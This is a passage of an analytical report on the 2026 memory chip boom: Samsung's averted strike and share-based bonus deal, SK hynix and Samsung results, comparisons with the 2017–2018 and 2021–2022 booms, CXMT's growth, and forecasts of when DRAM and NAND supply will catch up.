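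The union planned an 18-day strike from 21 May. Engadget reported that nearly 48,000 people, 38% of Samsung's workforce in South Korea, intended to walk out, while heise relayed a lower estimate of 26,000, mainly in the chip factories. Analysts quoted by All About Industries thought the affected plants' DRAM production could fall by 3–4% and their NAND production by 2–3%. If those are shares of a year's output, the DRAM loss would equal 11 to 15 days of production, so most of the lines would have had to stop for most of the strike. That estimate is probably pessimistic, although the number of wafers moving through the factories dropped sharply on the night after a union meeting on 23 April.

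Buyers could not easily have replaced a loss of that size. The loss might also have raised the price of Samsung's remaining output, which is one reason to be careful with estimates of what the strike would have cost the company.

Fortune (2026) cites such an estimate from Jay Kwon, an analyst at JPMorgan. Kwon expected the strike to cost Samsung more than 4 trillion won in revenue, and the union's full demands to reduce 2026 operating profit by 7–12% through higher labour costs. Fortune gives the combined effect on profit as 2.1–3.5 trillion won, which can't be right, because 7% of Samsung's first-quarter profit alone is 4 trillion. The total is probably ten times too small, since 21–35 trillion would be 7–12% of an annual profit of around 300 trillion.

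On these figures, the bonuses were worth far more than the strike would have cost, which helps explain why both sides held out for so long. Government mediators helped them reach a deal the day before the planned strike. The deal sets aside 10.5% of the chip division's profit for a special bonus with no upper limit. This comes on top of the existing cash bonus, which is still capped at 50% of salary. JURIST's *Samsung Electronics reaches last-minute wage deal with labor union* (2026) gives the pool as 11.5–12% of operating profit, presumably because it counts both bonuses.

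Samsung will pay the special bonus entirely in shares, and only if it meets performance targets. Employees can sell a third of the shares at once and must hold the rest for longer, according to Digital Today. A 10.5% share of the chip division's first-quarter profit would add 5.6 trillion won to the bonus pool. Like Macronix, which has to pay employees 15% of its profits, Samsung now has a labour cost that rises with memory prices.

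Sobhan (2026), in *Samsung avoids strike as workers approve massive bonus deal*, put the bonus at about $370,000 for each eligible employee in 2026. More than 60% of the workforce qualified. The rest, most of whom make phones, televisions and appliances, had much less to gain. Bonuses also vary within the chip division, because 60% of the pool goes to individual business units, which favours memory. Loss-making units will get a lower rate from the 2027 payout.

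The vote divided along the same lines. Quartz (2026) reported that 73.7% of the 62,616 members who voted accepted the deal. In the largest union, where 80–90% of members work in the chip division, 80.6% voted in favour, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Performance Bonus Agreement Passed with 73.7% Approval*. In the smaller National Samsung Electronics Union, 21.1% did. Reuters' *Samsung workers approve pay deal, shares surge* (2026) reported that Samsung's shares rose 6% on the day of the result.

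Samsung's largest union lost many of its members after winning most of what its chip workers wanted. *Samsung's biggest union loses majority status after bonus talks* (Fan, 2026) reports that the union had lost its majority status by early June. That could make future negotiations harder, since Samsung may have to bargain with several groups that want different things.

SK hynix settled its own wage talks in September without a strike. Nam (2026) reported in *SK hynix unions agree to receive half of bonuses in cash* that its production workers rejected a 60–40 split before agreeing to take half of their bonuses in cash and half in shares. The vote was fairly close, with 57% in favour.

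### Results up to the third quarter

The table's second-quarter figures for SK hynix are estimates based on the growth rates in *SK하이닉스, 분기 매출 첫 100조 돌파…영업익 83조원 '사상 최대'* (박, 2026). Samsung's third-quarter figures come from *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (Xinhua, 2026), and DRAM revenue comes from TrendForce's rankings.

| 2026 | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
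| SK hynix: revenue (trillion won) | 52.6 | about 79 | 104.6 |
| SK hynix: operating profit (trillion won) | 37.6 | about 60 | 83.3 |
| SK hynix: operating margin | 72% | about 76% | 80% |
| Samsung's chip division: revenue (trillion won) | 81.7 | – | 147.1 |
| Samsung's chip division: operating profit (trillion won) | 53.7 | – | 106.5 |
| Samsung's chip division: operating margin | 66% | – | 72% |
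| SK hynix: DRAM revenue ($ billion) | 28.0 | 38.6 | 55.3 |
| Samsung: DRAM revenue ($ billion) | 37.3 | 61.0 | 72.8 |

SK hynix's operating profit grew 2.2-fold from the first quarter to the third, and Samsung's chip profit doubled. Both grew faster in dollars because the won rose about 11% over the period. *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026) gives a dollar figure for SK hynix that is about 2.5 times the first quarter's.

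SK hynix fell further behind Samsung in DRAM in the second quarter, when HBM again limited its average price. Its market share dropped to 24.9%, against 39.4% for Samsung. In the third quarter, SK hynix's DRAM revenue rose 43.4%, compared with 19.4% for Samsung. Evertiq reports that SK hynix's average price grew the most among the three largest makers because of sharp increases for cloud customers. SK hynix only partly caught up, with third-quarter DRAM revenue at 3.2 times its level in the fourth quarter of 2025, compared with 3.8 times for Samsung.

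SK hynix expected the newer HBM4 to overtake HBM3E in both shipments and revenue in the fourth quarter. S&P Global (2026) reported that Samsung expected its HBM4 sales to triple in the third quarter, and TrendForce says those shipments raised Samsung's average price. According to 凤凰网科技's summary of a Counterpoint report, Samsung could become the largest HBM supplier in 2027. SK hynix would then lose its lead just as HBM was becoming more profitable again.

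Almost all of Samsung's profit now comes from chips. Its other businesses earned about 3.5 trillion won in the first quarter and 0.9 trillion in the third. Samsung buys memory for its own products, and in April it blamed memory costs or shortages for weaker earnings from small screens and at Harman, its car-electronics and audio subsidiary. Overall, the group still benefits greatly from high memory prices.

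SK hynix's net profit fell in the third quarter while its operating profit rose. Telecompaper's *SK Hynix posts record operating profit on AI demand* reports that net profit fell 58% from the second quarter, to 39.8 trillion won, which implies about 95 trillion in the second quarter. That was far more than the company earned from its operations, so using net profit to measure the boom would have exaggerated it in the second quarter and suggested a slump in the third.

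By the end of September, SK hynix had 98.7 trillion won more in cash than in debt, up from 35 trillion in March. It planned to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026 through dividends and buybacks. It had also signed long-term agreements with 14 large customers, covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. As in most of Micron's agreements, prices follow the market within an agreed range. If market prices double again, SK hynix should therefore have less of its output tied to old prices.

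## Earlier memory booms, and whether this one will last

In the decade before the current boom, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron had two others, and both ended in slumps. All three companies had heavy losses in the 2023 slump.

### The booms of 2017–2018 and 2021–2022

DRAM prices began climbing in the second half of 2016. Phone makers were fitting more memory, cloud companies were building data centres, and memory makers had held back on investment during the previous slump. NAND ran short too, because makers lost output while converting their lines from flat to stacked cells. DRAM contract prices rose for nine quarters in a row. Prices began falling in late 2018, when phone sales weakened and cloud companies paused buying to use up the chips they had. SK hynix's operating profit fell 87% in 2019, but all three makers stayed profitable for the year.

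The next boom came with the pandemic, when people bought PCs to work and study at home. Other kinds of chip were scarce, and device makers stocked up on memory while they waited for them. DRAM contract prices rose for only three quarters, in 2021, though profits held up until mid-2022 because shipments kept growing. Then inflation reduced sales of phones and PCs, and customers used the memory they had stockpiled instead of buying more. In the quarter to March 2023 Micron's gross margin was minus 33%, largely because it wrote down unsold chips by $1.4 billion.

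The table's figures for the earlier booms come from the companies' own results. Micron's gross margins exclude share-based pay, and its slump figures are for fiscal years.

| | 2017–2018 | 2021–2022 | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in DRAM contract prices | 9 quarters | 3 quarters | At least 6 quarters so far |
| Micron's peak gross margin | 61% | 48% | 87% |
| SK hynix's peak operating margin | 57% | 35% | 80% |
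| Samsung chip division's peak operating margin | 55% | 38% | 72% |
| Micron in the slump | $2.7 billion net profit (2020) | $5.8 billion net loss (2023) | – |
| SK hynix in the slump | 2.7 trillion won operating profit (2019) | 7.7 trillion won operating loss (2023) | – |
| Samsung's chip division in the slump | 14.0 trillion won operating profit (2019) | 14.9 trillion won operating loss (2023) | – |

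The 2023 slump also helped cause the present shortage. Makers cut output and investment to stop the losses, and SK hynix more than halved its investment for that year. So when AI demand spread to ordinary memory, the industry had little spare capacity.

### How a boom turns into a slump

Small imbalances between supply and demand change memory prices a lot, because a laptop or server needs its memory whatever the price. Assume that buyers cut their purchases by only 0.2% for each 1% rise in price. If supply falls short by a fraction s, the price must then rise by a factor of (1 − s)^(−1/0.2) to bring demand down to the available supply. A 5% shortfall therefore raises the price by 29%, and a 5% surplus lowers it by 22%.

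High prices lead every maker to build factories at about the same time. The factories take years to finish, so no maker sees the effect of the others' decisions until the new chips reach the market together.

Buyers' inventories make the turn from boom to bust sharper. Suppose PC makers use 100 units of memory a quarter and normally hold 50 in reserve. Fearing a shortage, they double the reserve over two quarters by buying 125 units in each, some of them from memory makers' own inventories. When the fear passes, they run the reserve back down at the same pace and buy 75 a quarter. Their purchases fall by 40%, although they still use 100 units a quarter. If new factories have raised output to 120 by then, memory makers are left with 45 unsold units in each of those quarters.

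Prices can then fall below cost, because much of a chip's cost is for machines the maker has already paid for. If a chip costs 50 to make, and 30 of that is wear on those machines, the maker spends only 20 in cash. At a price of 35, it reports a loss of 15 on each chip, but it would be worse off if it stopped production.

### The case that this boom is different

Most of those predicting a long shortage sell memory. TechSpot's *SK Hynix predicts memory crunch will peak in 2027* (2026) reported in July that SK Hynix expected the shortage to continue through 2030. That month, Samsung executive Jaejune Kim expected it to worsen in 2027 and last through 2028, according to DIGITIMES. ADATA warned that DRAM could stay short for another ten years (TechSpot's *NAND shortages could finally ease in 2027* (2026)). All three companies gain if customers believe them, because worried customers sign contracts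 sooner and accept worse terms.

The best argument that this boom will last is the time it takes to add supply. Micron's new factories start between 2027 and 2030, and Sanjay Mehrotra said output becomes meaningful only "a few quarters after initial output". *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says* (Swain, 2026) also quotes him as having no "line of sight" to when supply and demand will balance. But a construction delay only postpones new supply, and it could make a glut worse if makers commit to more factories while they wait for the first ones.

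Inventories and prices support the sellers' case better. Evertiq reports that chip makers' inventories were at historic lows in the second quarter of 2026, and Micron still described its own as extremely tight at the end of its summer quarter. *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026) reports that in November Team Group's chief executive, Gerry Chen, said spot prices were 30–50% above contract prices. Such a premium is a sign of shortage. Chen has inventory to sell, but he also complained about having to pay the premium, so this evidence is better than a seller's forecast.

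Multi-year agreements with customers could make the next slump milder. Samsung is moving 60–70% of its capacity into binding agreements of this kind, and SK hynix and Micron have signed similar deals. The investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated that conventional DRAM prices over the next two years would have to end up 32–54% below its main forecast before customers had a real financial reason to break the agreements (张, 2026, *强劲的2027、审慎的2028*).

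The agreements protect some sellers better than others. Suppose customers have committed to buying 65% of the industry's output and total demand drops by 10%. The committed customers still have to buy their 65%, so the whole drop comes out of the other 35%, where sales shrink by 29%. Macronix, which had no long-term agreements, and the module makers, which sell much of their memory at current prices, would bear most of that decline.

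### The case for another slump

Willy Shih of Harvard Business School, who has no obvious stake in memory prices, warned in May that memory booms have always ended once new supply arrived. He expected the new factories to begin volume production in late 2027 or 2028. Investors had the same worry by July, when *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) reported that the rally in memory shares had stalled.

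The makers' expansion plans give them reason to worry. SK hynix has brought forward the completion of its four-factory site at Yongin from 2045 to 2033 and will spend about 54 trillion won on two new factories, including one at Yongin. Samsung has started an HBM plant about a year early. SK hynix evidently believes its own forecast, but the forecast becomes less likely to come true as its rivals act on the same belief.

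Duplicate orders may be inflating demand. A buyer that needs 100 chips and expects to receive 60% of what it orders has a reason to order 167. Once suppliers can fill orders in full, it orders 100, and demand seems to fall by 40%. Phone and PC brands had this motive in early 2026, when suppliers were rationing memory, but there is little direct evidence that they acted on it. Take-or-pay contracts make false orders expensive, so any padding is probably in orders not covered by such contracts. Chinese cloud companies cut DRAM orders of this kind in late 2026, according to GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026). Those orders could have been padded, but a company that can't get AI processors would also cut its DRAM orders.

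Module makers were certainly building up inventory, as Han reported in September, but the amounts are too small to cause a downturn across the whole market. The NT$50 billion that ADATA planned to hold is less than 1% of what the industry earned from DRAM in the third quarter. Cloud companies' inventories matter much more and are harder for outsiders to see.

Dependence on cloud spending is a bigger risk. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory takes nearly half of the largest cloud companies' capital budgets. In late November TrendForce found that companies throughout the supply chain were reviewing their plans for 2027 and 2028. 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026) lists their reasons. American policy could slow the building of data centres, Nvidia might change how it finances the smaller firms that rent out AI computing, and international tensions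 could affect where advanced chips go.

Buyers have also found ways to use less memory. Swain reports that since the first half of 2026, cloud companies and server makers have fitted some servers with 32- and 64-gigabyte modules instead of 96- and 128-gigabyte ones. The research firm IDC expected phone shipments to fall 16.7% in 2026.

### CXMT's growth

CXMT is China's largest DRAM maker and the fourth-largest in the world. TrendForce's first-quarter ranking put Nanya fourth, presumably because it did not yet list CXMT separately. CXMT's DRAM revenue doubled from $7.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $14.6 billion in the second, and its market share rose from 7.6% to 9.5%.

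Most of that increase came from price. If CXMT's prices rose about 60%, in line with contract prices generally, it shipped about 24% more memory than in the previous quarter. That would be a large increase for three months, so its prices probably rose faster than average.

CXMT's revenue growth then slowed to 19% in the third quarter, less than the industry's. Its revenue for the quarter was $17.8 billion (Zhang, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, 2026). According to Counterpoint, CXMT's share fell from 10% to 9%, still well above the 5% of a year earlier (박, *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*, 2026). Counterpoint thought the share could slip further as Samsung and SK hynix sell more HBM4.

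A lack of money will not hold CXMT back. *长鑫科技前三季净利1320.4亿元* (杨, 2026) reports a third-quarter gross margin of 89.5%, higher than Micron's, and operating cash flow of 254.8 billion yuan (about $38 billion) over nine months. By comparison, Micron planned to spend roughly $27 billion on factories in fiscal 2026.

Goldman Sachs assumes that CXMT's bit output will grow 48% in 2026, 36% in 2027 and 32% in 2028. The bank expects the DRAM shortfall to shrink from 5.1% in 2027 to 1.2% in 2028, partly because of CXMT and partly because demand for phones and PCs is weaker, according to 김 (2026), in *반도체 호시절도 내년까지"…삼전닉스 목표가 잇따라 낮춘 IB들*. Assuming CXMT made a tenth of the world's DRAM in 2026 and other makers' output grows 20% a year, the 2028 shortfall would be about 3.6% if CXMT also grew only 20% a year. CXMT's growth could therefore determine whether DRAM is clearly short in 2028 or close to balance,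 but the company is too small to create a large glut alone.

### When supply will catch up

Chip makers, banks and research firms gave quite different dates. The table lists their latest forecasts. The one from the Chinese consultancy Sigmaintell comes from Chiang's *Sigmaintell* (2026), and the one from GF Securities comes from TechRadar's *Ready for a return to 'pre-AI pricing' with RAM*.

| Forecaster | Reported in 2026 | Forecast | Position |
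|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | July | Shortage worse in 2027, lasting through 2028 | Chip maker |
| ADATA | July | DRAM possibly short for ten more years | Module maker |
| Sigmaintell | September | Gap much narrower in 2027, possible downturn in 2029 | Research firm |
| Micron | October | 2027 and 2028 much tighter than 2026, no date for balance | Chip maker |
| SK hynix | October | Shortage until 2030 | Chip maker |
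| Team Group | November | Balance in the second half of 2028 at the earliest | Module maker |
| Morgan Stanley | November | New factories from late 2027, weaker profits from 2028 | Bank |
| Counterpoint | November | DRAM prices stable around mid-2027 | Research firm |
| Goldman Sachs | November | DRAM near balance in 2028, prices down 19% | Bank |
| TrendForce | November | NAND prices falling by the second quarter of 2027, DRAM prices from the first quarter of 2028 | Research firm |
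| GF Securities | December | DRAM prices halving in 2028 | Broker |

Module makers are the only firms in the table that buy most of their chips, and they also profit from high prices. The main evidence of what cloud companies expect is their contracts. Some have committed to buying until 2030 or 2031, which suggests that they fear running short. Few of the contracts fix prices, so these commitments don't mean that the companies expect prices to be high.

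*Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* (Morales, 2026) contrasts TrendForce's date with the makers' later ones. TrendForce sells its research to both buyers and sellers, so it has less reason than the makers to favor one side. But it underestimated price rises several times in this boom, so its DRAM date could be too early. The date could also be too late, because in TrendForce's weaker scenario server purchases slow more sharply, buyers run down their stocks, and DRAM prices start falling in the last quarter of 2027.

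Banks can profit from trading whichever way prices go, and Goldman Sachs still recommended buying shares in both Samsung and SK hynix after cutting its target prices. On 23 November Samsung's shares closed at their lowest since 31 March and SK hynix's at their lowest since 13 April. Investors were paying no more for either company than before it published its first-quarter results, even though profits had since doubled.

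The NAND market looks likely to turn down in the first half of 2027. TrendForce expects supply to grow 25–30% that year, and cloud companies have already cut orders. For DRAM, the most plausible year is 2028, because the new factories and CXMT's expansion should together start to affect supply then.

Prices could fall in 2028 and still be well above their earlier levels. Goldman Sachs expects conventional DRAM to cost 32% more on average in 2027 than in 2026, then 19% less in 2028. If those changes are applied to the index of TrendForce's contract prices, prices hardly rise after the end of 2026, and their 2028 average is still about five times the level of the third quarter of 2025. GF Securities expects the price to fall from $16 a gigabyte to $8, compared with about $3.40 in the third quarter of 2025 by Counterpoint's figures.

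Chip makers could therefore stay very profitable through a severe fall in prices. Goldman Sachs modelled a price drop like those in recent bad slumps and found that Samsung's operating profit in 2028 would be 54% below the main forecast, with an operating margin of 35%. In 2021, a fall in prices of about half would have eliminated Micron's gross profit. If prices halved from their summer 2026 level and Micron's costs per chip stayed the same, its gross margin would still be 74%, the same as in its record quarter to February.
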